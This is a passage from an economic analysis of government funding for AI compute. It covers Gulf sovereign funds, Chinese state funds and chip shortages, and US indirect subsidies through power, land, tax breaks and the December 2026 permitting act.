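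The change in priorities began before the war. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) study of the funds' domestic role notes that PIF was already reassessing its most expensive projects. AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF's Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* (2026) finds that PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 seems to put returns ahead of asset growth. Economy minister Faisal Alibrahim described the new approach as spending "at the right cost" instead of "at any cost", according to Ya Libnan's *Saudi Arabia shifts Vision 2030 spending amid economic and security pressure* (2026).

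Abu Dhabi has changed course less. Mubadala was the most active Gulf investor, with $26.2 billion by early October, but there are some signs of strain in Abu Dhabi too. In May, Wallstreetcn reported that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had sold billions of dollars of American shares and suggested that it needed cash, though funds also sell shares for many ordinary reasons. L'imad plans to spend billions on ports outside the strait. ADIA has almost no investments at home, so it would have to change its purpose to pay for reconstruction.

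### Do the funds keep paying after losses?

Many people assume that Gulf money is price-insensitive, and there are good reasons to expect this. Saudi Arabia wants AI to produce 12 percent of its GDP by the end of the decade and the UAE wants 40 percent by 2031, because both need an economy that can survive without oil. AI deals also tie them to the United States, which protects them. The funds can wait decades for a return, and few people outside the ruling families can block their investments. Mason's *The Power of Capital* finds that Gulf funds are also investing more in defense industries in response to threats in the region.

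The Gulf funds' losses elsewhere are better evidence of whether they invest regardless of price than their profitable AI investments are. A state indifferent to price and an ordinary investor would both have bought Anthropic shares that were rising.

PIF and Mubadala were the largest outside investors in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, a technology fund that Masayoshi Son launched in 2017. Much of their money was in units that paid a fixed 7 percent a year, which protected them from part of the risk. The fund lost heavily on the office-rental company WeWork, which later went bankrupt. Neither PIF nor Mubadala joined the second Vision Fund, and SoftBank had to finance nearly all of it. Both kept investing in technology through other channels, so they seem to have lost faith in Son's fund more than in the industry.

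Shares in Lucid, an American maker of electric cars, fell more than 90 percent from their 2021 peak, but its majority owner, PIF, kept putting money in and committed about $3.5 billion in 2024 alone. PIF still has to support the company financially, according to *Saudi Arabia's $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026). Besides a return, PIF wants a national car industry, which Lucid's factory in Saudi Arabia is supposed to start. PIF doesn't rescue everything it owns, though. Its golf league, LIV Golf, filed for bankruptcy in September 2026.

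Neom, a new city in the Saudi desert, is the best test of how far strategic spending can go, because the crown prince made it the centerpiece of his plan for the country. Semafor reported that PIF kept spending billions on Neom and its other giant projects while their value declined, and that Callen urged the fund to review them. PIF eventually cut back. *Saudi economy redraws ambitions* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Neom's budget for 2026 to 2030 includes $16 billion to terminate contracts, so for a time the government will spend more on canceling parts of the city than on building them. Finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan said the government had "absolutely no ego" about canceling projects that no longer made economic sense.

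Hancock attributes the cuts mainly to pressure on the budget. PIF's poor returns alone had not stopped the spending. Callen calculates that PIF's investments lost 2.2 percent in 2024 and about twice that in 2025, while global stock markets rose more than 40 percent over the two years. PIF (2026) reports that its net profit more than doubled in 2025, but MEED puts the 2024 profit at only $6.9 billion, after a 60 percent fall. Twice that profit would still be a return of only about 1.5 percent on PIF's assets.

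The Gulf funds are therefore more tolerant of losses than indifferent to price. They can accept bad returns for years when a project serves a national purpose, but they cut back when cash runs short. Humain and Stargate UAE resemble Lucid in that they are meant to build a domestic industry, so their owners would probably support them through a slump. The stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the Vision Fund investment, which PIF and Mubadala did not repeat. This comparison rests on only four cases, three of them purely Saudi, and may apply less well to Abu Dhabi, which has much more money per citizen and has had fewer public failures.

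A crash could also change what the funds buy. If American owners had to sell half-empty data centers at a discount, a Gulf fund with cash could get far more compute by buying them than by building new ones. That would keep existing chips running and might help a lab that rented them survive. But it would do little for AI scaling, because the purchases would not lead to orders for new chips.

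## Chinese state and local-government funding of AI compute

In China, far more officials have a say over public money for AI than in the Gulf. The central government runs national funds, provinces and cities run thousands of their own, state-owned banks lend, and state-owned telecom companies build data centers. Reuters estimated in November 2025 that AI data center projects in China had received more than $100 billion of state funding since 2021. Most of it went into buildings, chips and equipment, though the total would be enough to pay for dozens of frontier training runs.

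### The national funds

The largest national fund invests in chips. The third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund") raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, about as much as the first two phases combined, according to Fortune (2024). It is supposed to last 15 years, which averages about 23 billion yuan a year.

The first two phases of China's Big Fund paid largely for chip factories. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes a shift toward chipmaking equipment, AI chips and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. The disclosed deals are small, and one of the flagship investments is 450 million yuan for a company that makes equipment for stacking memory chips. These investments don't fund model training, but they may determine how many chips Chinese labs can buy in five years.

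In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund, which Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, describe as a way to speed up strategic investments. The chip fund supplied all 60 billion yuan, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, so adding the two funds together would count that money twice. The official in charge called the AI fund "national-level patient capital", but *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025) reports that it is meant for early-stage projects, and frontier labs are past that stage.

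The national venture capital guidance fund has a stricter version of the same limitation. Nover reports that planners expect it to bring in $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms. When it opened in December 2025, its rules capped each investment at 50 million yuan (about $7 million) and excluded companies worth more than 500 million yuan. The maximum investment is enough to rent less than 1 percent of the chip-hours in a training run the size of Grok 4's.

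Companies owned by the central government have a further 51 billion yuan fund. It covers strategic industries in general and has five years to invest, with a possible two-year extension, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025).

### City and provincial funds

Most Chinese state investment funds are local. In a government guidance fund, a city or province puts up part of the money, invites other investors to add the rest and usually hires a manager to choose companies. The research firm Zero2IPO counted 2,178 such funds at the end of 2024, with about 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of commitments. This total is a poor measure of AI funding because it covers every industry and includes money that investors have promised but not paid.

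In Shanghai's third batch of investments, three city funds chose 17 smaller funds, six of them for AI, and planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of a combined 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Other investors would add almost four yuan for each yuan from the city's funds. These investors often include state banks, state companies and other local governments, so the ratio overstates how much private money a city attracts.

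Cities want companies that will hire people and pay taxes locally, which favors applications over frontier training. Song (2026) reports in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* that the city's 20 billion yuan fund is part of a plan to make it a hub for "vertical" models, which are built for particular industries. Some local money does reach model developers. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (around $250 million) into Zhipu, now called Z.ai. That amount matters to a lab of Zhipu's size but would cover less than a third of an $800 million training run.

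### Banks, telecom companies and western data centers

China's three policy banks, which lend for government purposes, put 500 billion yuan into infrastructure and industrial projects in October 2025. AI was one of several eligible fields. Bank of China, a state-controlled commercial bank, promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing for AI companies and their suppliers over five years. Most of this is credit, and repayment is much easier to secure from a data center with a long lease to Alibaba than from an experimental training run.

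The state telecom companies build and own computing centers. China Mobile, the largest, planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing in 2025, a quarter of its capital expenditure. It rents capacity to government agencies and companies. It has also developed its own models, but none is among China's best.

Under the "East Data, West Compute" plan, China's central planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has since 2022 steered companies and local governments toward building data centers in eight hubs, many in western and northern provinces with cheap land and electricity. Direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by mid-2024, and officials said it had led to more than 200 billion yuan of investment in total. Distance delays answers to users on the coast but hardly matters for training, which can run for weeks without user contact. DeepSeek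 is building a large data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The plan can therefore help frontier training, mainly by providing power and networks.

### Vouchers and power discounts

Compute vouchers come closest to paying for training directly, because companies spend them on renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025, on top of the programs in Beijing and Shenzhen. The three cities' programs total about 1.2 billion yuan, or $170 million, roughly a fifth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. The programs divide this money among many companies. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that a typical voucher was worth between $140,000 and $280,000, enough for a start-up to adapt an existing model.

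In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that subsidies in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity to do the same work as Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. With the full discount, their users would pay 65 to 75 percent as much for electricity as H20 users paying the full rate.

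The electricity discount can change which chips a company buys, but it has little effect on how much the company builds. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity cost 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 50 percent discount would save 3.5 billion yuan, or $500 million, a year. That is a little over 1 percent of the cost of building and equipping the data center, which is about $38 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

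The people who decide on the spending are often not the ones who bear the loss:

| Channel | Who decides | Who bears a loss | What it mostly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third chip fund | Fund managers under the Finance Ministry | The ministry, state banks and other state investors | Chip equipment, packaging and design |
| National AI fund | Fund managers, guided by two ministries | The chip fund's investors | Early-stage AI companies |
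| Local guidance funds | Cities, provinces and their managers | Local budgets and co-investors | Young companies, local industry |
| Policy banks | Bank managers, following central priorities | The banks, and ultimately the state | Infrastructure |
| State telecom companies | Company managers, following central priorities | The companies, including minority shareholders | Data centers and networks |
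| Compute vouchers | City governments | City budgets | Small companies' chip rental |
| Power discounts | Provincial governments | Local budgets | Running Chinese chips |
| East Data, West Compute | NDRC and the hub provinces | Companies and local governments | Buildings, power and networks |

### How much an official may lose

Officials used to have good reason to avoid risky investments, because investigators could treat a loss as misuse of state property. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance on government investment funds that tells evaluators to tolerate normal investment risk and to judge a fund over its whole life rather than by the loss on one project or in one year.

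Local rules specify how large a loss is allowed. The Guangzhou Development District allows a single seed investment to lose everything. Chengdu's high-tech zone lets its seed funds lose up to 80 percent of their money and sets lower limits, down to 30 percent, for funds that back more mature companies. If a seed fund with an 80 percent limit invested 1 billion yuan equally in 50 start-ups, 40 of them could become worthless. The city would lose 800 million yuan, but the officials would not be penalized if they had followed the procedures.

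Such rules suit many small bets. An $800 million training run would cost more than five times this whole fund, and one failure would use up the money. The rules also offer no protection against corruption charges, which have brought down several former executives of the Big Fund since 2022.

The January 2025 guidance also directs county governments to set up new funds very sparingly and forbids governments to use new funds to lure companies from elsewhere. Weak local finances limit government funds further. Local governments' income from land sales fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, and in November 2024 the central government approved a 10 trillion yuan program to refinance their hidden debts. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

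Even if a city doesn't punish its officials for losing money on investments, falling revenue can leave it with nothing to invest. The central government can borrow much more, so it would have to make any decision to keep funding AI after private investors left.

### The idle computing centers

The wave of computing centers announced in 2023 and 2024 is the strongest evidence that Chinese officials will spend with little regard for returns. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers announced more than 500 projects in those years and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Chinese media reported that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused. Many of the developers were new to the business and chose sites far from customers. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen from a peak of 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

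Reuters reported somewhat higher utilization, 20 to 30 percent, in July 2025. Neither estimate comes from a full public survey. Officials put occupancy in the eight national hubs at about 63 percent in 2024, but that was the share of server racks that held equipment, and the chips in a full rack can sit idle.

Kornai's soft budget constraint explains part of the waste. Local officials got credit for starting projects, while state banks and later administrations had to deal with any buildings left empty. Very little of the money went to anyone who could train a frontier model. The centers also had small clusters of mixed chips, whereas a large training run needs tens of thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them.

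Beijing reacted fairly quickly. Developers or officials canceled more than 100 projects in the 18 months before July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. Reuters reported that the NDRC had begun a national review and wanted new centers to show purchase agreements and a minimum rate of use. The NDRC was also working with the state telecom companies on a network to sell spare capacity across the country, with common standards for connecting the centers by 2028. Such a network can give distant customers capacity for small jobs, but it can't turn scattered centers into a good training cluster.

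Demand has since grown rapidly. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and its related services processed about 16 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in May 2025. By mid-2026 it was over 180 trillion a day, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Customers are probably now using some of the capacity that looked wasted in early 2025, at least where the chips were new enough.

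### Do state funds choose good companies?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. At the time of investment, these firms looked weaker than the ones private funds chose. They later grew faster, and private investors often invested in the same firms after the state did.

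This could mean officials found good firms that private investors had overlooked, often in poorer regions. But a small firm can double its output more easily than a large one, and firms with state backing win government customers. The comparison doesn't support conclusions about frontier labs, because they are only a handful of the thousands of cases.

In *Investing with the Government*, a field experiment by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, managers of Chinese investment firms rated possible investors in their funds. The managers generally disliked investors with government ties, apparently because they feared interference, and the most successful private firms disliked them most. If the best managers avoid a state fund, it has to choose among the rest. Chinese AI labs with plenty of private offers could avoid state money for the same reason.

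### Private money in China

Chinese internet companies spend far more than the national funds do. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. ByteDance planned 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure for 2026, according to the Financial Times, and Tencent spent about 77 billion yuan in 2024. Together these come to around 360 billion yuan (about $50 billion) a year, which is more than the third chip fund has in total but only about 7 percent of what the four largest American companies plan to spend in 2026.

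The whole state sector may spend more than these companies. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China would spend 600 to 700 billion yuan on AI infrastructure that year, with 400 billion from the government and about 170 billion from the internet companies. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the companies' own plans, though those include overseas data centers and spending unrelated to AI. If the estimate is roughly right, the state, which trains none of China's best models, pays for more than half of the country's build-out.

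The leading labs have relied mainly on private money. Until 2026, DeepSeek's only source of funds was High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in June, including 20 billion from Liang himself. In May, Liang had repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The clearest case of ideological funding in China therefore comes from a private founder. His 20 billion yuan would pay for four or five months of an $8 billion research program.

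Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions later joined DeepSeek's October round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. This brought state money directly to a frontier lab that planned to spend it on training and compute. But DeepSeek could probably have raised most of the money without the state, since it had doubled its target during the negotiations and Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest prospective investors.

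Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has also found investors easily. In July it sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). By October its valuation had reached about $50 billion and it was preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*).

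### What Beijing wants from AI

Official plans mostly suggest that Chinese leaders aim to spread the use of AI. Leaders who considered AGI a decisive prize might instead keep funding frontier training at almost any price. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Eight central agencies then applied the same approach to factories in the MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). A country could meet these targets through wide use of adequate models, even ones a year behind the frontier.

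The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the Chinese state as steering the country's AI labs. Beijing can influence private companies through licenses, procurement, data rules and access to compute, so it has little need to own them, and a takeover could drive away the researchers who make the labs valuable. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American labs already supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

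Some evidence also supports the decisive-prize reading. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. News reports in 2025 described restrictions on foreign travel by DeepSeek employees, which would make sense if officials regarded their knowledge as a strategic asset. The state also became a DeepSeek shareholder, which fits the same reading. A government that believed in a decisive prize would also have reasons to keep that belief private.

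None of this is strong evidence. The Chinese term can equally mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. States guard many technologies they don't consider decisive, and investors with no interest in strategy also wanted DeepSeek's shares. A secret program would need a great many chips, which are so scarce in China that the commercial labs would notice the loss.

Chinese state spending fits the wide-use reading better. As of late 2026, Beijing pays for chip independence, infrastructure and applications, and leaves frontier training mostly to companies. This could change quickly, because the state already has the means to direct compute and capital. According to the Cairo Review, proof that American labs had crossed a dangerous capability threshold would be perhaps the most important reason for Beijing to take firmer control. Such proof could raise W, the value Chinese leaders put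 on winning, within weeks.

### Chips may run out before money

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Chinese policy adds to the scarcity. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign chips and to remove them from projects less than 30 percent complete. State-funded data centers therefore have fewer chips to choose from than privately funded ones.

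Chinese labs got around the shortage partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule should keep companies from evading chip restrictions through remote access (BIS 2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

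Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. A training run of Grok 4's size would take 60 years on that many chips at 35 percent utilization. The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

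Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese model was about three months behind in early December. The longer delays are forecasts and depend heavily on how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Still, Moonshot had raised more money than it asked for only four months earlier. Liang Wenfeng said of DeepSeek in 2024, "Money has never been the problem for us", and said the chip bans were.

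Domestic chips can replace some of the lost supply. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, which are about four fifths as fast as an H100, they could in theory complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three and a half months at 35 percent utilization. In practice, Huawei's chips are harder to train on than Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

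The chip shortage wouldn't necessarily prevent Beijing from funding one frontier training run, but Beijing would have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers. It could do that by administrative order as easily as by paying more. A bigger compute budget would mostly raise prices until Chinese factories could produce more chips, so the Big Fund's spending on equipment is more useful to future scaling than another round of vouchers.

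If Chinese companies stopped investing in AI because it was no longer profitable, a state buyer could get chips without outbidding them. It would still be limited to chips that China could make or had already imported, plus any that the US government licensed for export.

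## Indirect subsidy through energy, land, permits and taxes

A government can subsidize AI scaling indirectly by leasing land to data center developers, speeding up their permits, connecting them to the grid sooner or taxing them less. These measures lower the cost of compute without the government buying chips or compute. Much of this subsidy never appears as spending in a budget, so nobody in government has to decide whether a larger training run is worth the money.

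### What a one-gigawatt data center costs to run

Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data center covers the computing equipment and the building around it. Buildings of this size, with their cooling and electrical equipment, typically cost a little over $10 billion, so a reasonable split is $26 billion for chips, servers and networking and $12 billion for everything else. Suppose the chips last five years and the building 15, investors want 10 percent a year, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaving out staff and maintenance, the yearly cost is about $9.3 billion:

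| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $5.2 billion | 56% |
| Financing | $2.4 billion | 26% |
| Electricity | $0.9 billion | 9% |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $0.8 billion | 9% |

Halving the price of electricity would save about $440 million a year, or 5 percent. The $50 billion training run that brings in $20 billion would then cost about $47.6 billion, leaving its funder $27.6 billion short. Even with free electricity, the gap would be about $25 billion.

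Opening a data center earlier can be worth much more. A finished building with no power costs its owner $100 million a month in financing. If the chips are already inside, they lose about $430 million of value a month, and the capital tied up in them costs another $220 million a month. A six-month wait would then cost $4.5 billion, as much as ten years of half-price electricity would save.

Companies try to avoid this by timing their chip deliveries, so the usual loss is probably closer to the lower figure, plus the profit from customers they couldn't serve.

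### Land and power

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to make land available for data centers, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Free land is a small subsidy. At $100,000 an acre, the land for a 1,000-acre campus costs $100 million, or 0.3 percent of the $38 billion. The power lines that already reach the sites may be more useful than the land. But building on federal land normally requires a federal environmental review, which a private site might not need.

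Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls power the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. Priority in the queue for a grid connection is therefore valuable, and grid operators have begun to offer it in exchange for new power plants. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., an area that includes the huge cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. Tiber Creek Group's *Spotlight BYOG* (2026) describes PJM's proposal for a faster track for large customers that bring their own generation.

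PJM filed a fuller plan in August, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. It would still let new large customers without their own supply connect, but utilities would cut their power first in a shortage.

At recent prices, a gas plant costs roughly $2.5 billion per gigawatt. If a data center's chips are already installed, the plant pays for itself if it lets the data center open four months sooner, even before counting the electricity the owner no longer has to buy. If only the building is finished, the opening has to come about two years sooner for the plant to pay for itself.

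The Energy Department can also order a power plant to stay open in an emergency, for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025 it did this for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, just before the plant was due to close, and it kept renewing the order. The owner put the net cost at $80 million through September 2025, which works out to about $160 million a year per gigawatt. Electricity customers across much of the Midwest pay for it. The department based the order on grid reliability, not AI, but new data centers can connect sooner to a grid with more plants.

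### Tax breaks

Most states charge sales tax on equipment, but more than 30 exempt data centers. At a 6 percent rate, the exemption is worth about $1.6 billion on $26 billion of equipment, and it applies again whenever the owner replaces the chips. By comparison, half-price electricity over five years would be worth about $1.7 billion in today's money. Virginia gave up nearly $1 billion of revenue through its sales tax exemption in fiscal 2023, and Texas officials estimated a similar loss for 2025.

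Accelerated depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit sooner. The tax law of July 2025 allows it to deduct the full cost in the first year instead of over six tax years. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a company that buys $26 billion of equipment pays $4.4 billion less tax in the first year, then more in later years because it has already used the deductions. The benefit is like an interest-free loan, worth about $800 million at a 10 percent interest rate.

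A company needs taxable profits to use the deduction right away. Meta has them, but OpenAI can only carry its losses forward to offset any future profits. If a slump wiped out profits across the industry, this tax break would lose much of its value when companies most needed help.

Suppose a government offered free land, half-price electricity, both tax breaks and a six-month head start. Over the life of the first set of chips, this package would be worth roughly $5 billion to $9 billion, or 14 to 25 percent of the cost. That could make a slightly unprofitable training run profitable, but the $50 billion run would still lose $17.5 billion even with 25 percent off. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubled every year while revenue stayed flat, a 25 percent discount would postpone the economic wall by about five months.

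American companies also have the two tax breaks already. Governments can't offer them a second time when investors leave.

### The permitting act of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. The Senate had passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House 249 to 176 on December 1. The act covers power lines, pipelines, solar farms and mines, among other things. Blum calls it "very much a data center bill" because it speeds up the power projects that data centers depend on, while noting that the text is not mainly about them.

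A data center on private land often doesn't need a lengthy federal environmental review, but a power line across federal land usually does. WTOP (2025), a Washington news station, cites research that found these reviews often run to nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years. Opponents could sue for up to six years after the approval, and a court that found a flaw could cancel the approval.

Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that under the Act, opponents have 150 days to sue, and only if they commented during the review. A court can send a flawed review back to the agency, but construction can continue while the agency corrects it. The Act also makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit, a protection renewable energy companies wanted after their disputes with the Trump administration.

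Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026) describes two main changes to transmission rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales and transmission between states, can approve interstate lines in more places when states do not. Regional grid operators must plan new lines and new power plants together at least every two years.

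The same law requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimated before the vote that data centers would pay $55 billion, $35 billion more than under the old policy. That estimate covers ten years, according to Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*.

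If American data centers draw an average of 50 gigawatts over the decade, the extra charge would be about $70 million a year per gigawatt, or less than 1 percent of the yearly cost. Opening one month earlier saves at least $100 million. A company could therefore support the Act purely out of self-interest, even though the Act raises its power bill. Google and Microsoft backed a House bill with a similar purpose, the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

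Supporters present the Act as a way to build more while protecting households. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat and one of its four sponsors, said it would end "data center free-loading", as ABC News reports in *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Jarrod Agen, who runs the White House's energy council, said it would release $1.5 trillion of energy investment that was stuck in the bureaucracy. Companies will probably build less than that, since some projects that get a permit still fail to find customers or financing. The climate group Evergreen Action supports the Act in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) because wind and solar farms need long power lines to reach cities.

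Most large environmental groups opposed it because of its limits on lawsuits and its help for gas pipelines. Several Native American tribes object to having a smaller role in reviews of historic sites.

The criticism that matters most for AI scaling is that the Act shields AI companies from market discipline. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue this in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, though they concede that the Act has no explicit bailout language. They use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition.

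They are right that a looser rule can be worth as much as a direct payment, and the benefit can be large because delays are costly. But "bailout" is a poor description of this law. A company needs a bailout when it can't pay its debts, usually because customers or lenders have left, and a faster permit for a power line doesn't bring them back. The Act also raises the industry's costs slightly. Their argument is stronger for other measures they list, such as lighter rules for data center debt.

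### Who would have built anyway

Some of this help has a strategic motive, but much of it would exist without any interest in AGI. The deduction for equipment applies to tractors as well as chips. States compete for data centers much as they compete for car factories, because they want construction jobs and property tax revenue. The federal land program is more clearly strategic, since Trump created it specifically for AI.

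The case for the permitting act was partly strategic and partly economic. E&E News quotes a House lawmaker who spoke of "winning the race to AI dominance" and, in the same statement, of protecting communities from higher electricity costs. Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, matches the act's provisions to the demands of an industry coalition, whose letter to Congress mentioned leadership in AI alongside cheaper electricity and more competitive manufacturing. Lobbyists seeking permits have an incentive to mention national security, so such letters are weak evidence of what motivated Congress. However, versions of permitting reform had stalled for decades, and AI's demand for electricity probably helped this one pass.

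How much investment a state tax break adds depends on whether one counts for the state or for the country. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the state's tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Most of those companies would presumably have built in another state, adding the same compute to the world.

Suppose every state has an exemption that lowers the cost of a data center by 4 percent, and companies respond by building 4 percent more. For every 100 gigawatts they would have built anyway, the states give up $156 billion and get 4 extra gigawatts. That is $39 billion for each additional gigawatt, about the price of building it outright. The states would give up less revenue for each additional gigawatt if companies responded more strongly to price, but in 2026 the shortage of chips and power limits how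 much more companies can build.

Faster access to power can have higher additionality because it relieves one of those shortages, but its effect still depends on the supply of chips. If the factories that make Nvidia's chips can't produce more, a new power line in Ohio mainly lets a company install chips there that it would otherwise have sent to Texas.

Faster permits and grid connections are most valuable in a boom, when companies have customers and are waiting for power. After a crash, developers would cancel projects and the queue for connections would shrink, so a place at the front would be worth little. Direct funding, by contrast, adds the most compute in a slump.

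The Act is also unlikely to add much compute before 2028. Federal agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and a long power line takes years to build even after it has every permit.

### Electricity bills and local opposition

A rise in electricity prices that hardly affects a data center can burden a household. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and the price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $329 for 2026–27. PJM's independent market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centers. A one-gigawatt data center would pay around $120 million a year at the new price, a little over 1 percent of its costs. Households pay the same price but have no AI revenue to cover it.

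Data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and Edwards cites an Energy Department projection of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Residents also complain about noise and water use. In the November 2026 midterm elections, data centers were an issue in races and ballot measures across the country.

Officials have responded by making data centers pay more. In March, leading AI companies signed a pledge with the White House to fund the power supply and grid upgrades for their data centers, whether or not they use the electricity. According to Latitude Media, the special rates that many utilities now charge data centers are essentially binding versions of that pledge. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands* lists eight states, including Virginia and Texas, that have adopted or advanced policies to make large users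 pay more of their costs.

These rules leave gaps. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that a FERC order on large users in PJM's region did not settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The new Act addresses that question, but FERC still has to write the detailed rules, and Geman expects companies to lobby hard over them.

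This makes it difficult for an American government to subsidize AI with cheap electricity, as some Chinese provinces do. Voters would see the cost on their bills. A government can more easily offer faster approval, because the data center pays for its power and any harm from weaker environmental review falls on fewer people.

Local opposition can still stop a project because cities and counties decide most zoning. The Act offers them technical advice about data centers but leaves those decisions to them. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Many of these may go ahead later or somewhere else, so the figure overstates the lost compute. But each month of delay costs a developer at least $100 million per gigawatt once the building is finished, and a hostile county council can cancel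 out much of the benefit of federal support.

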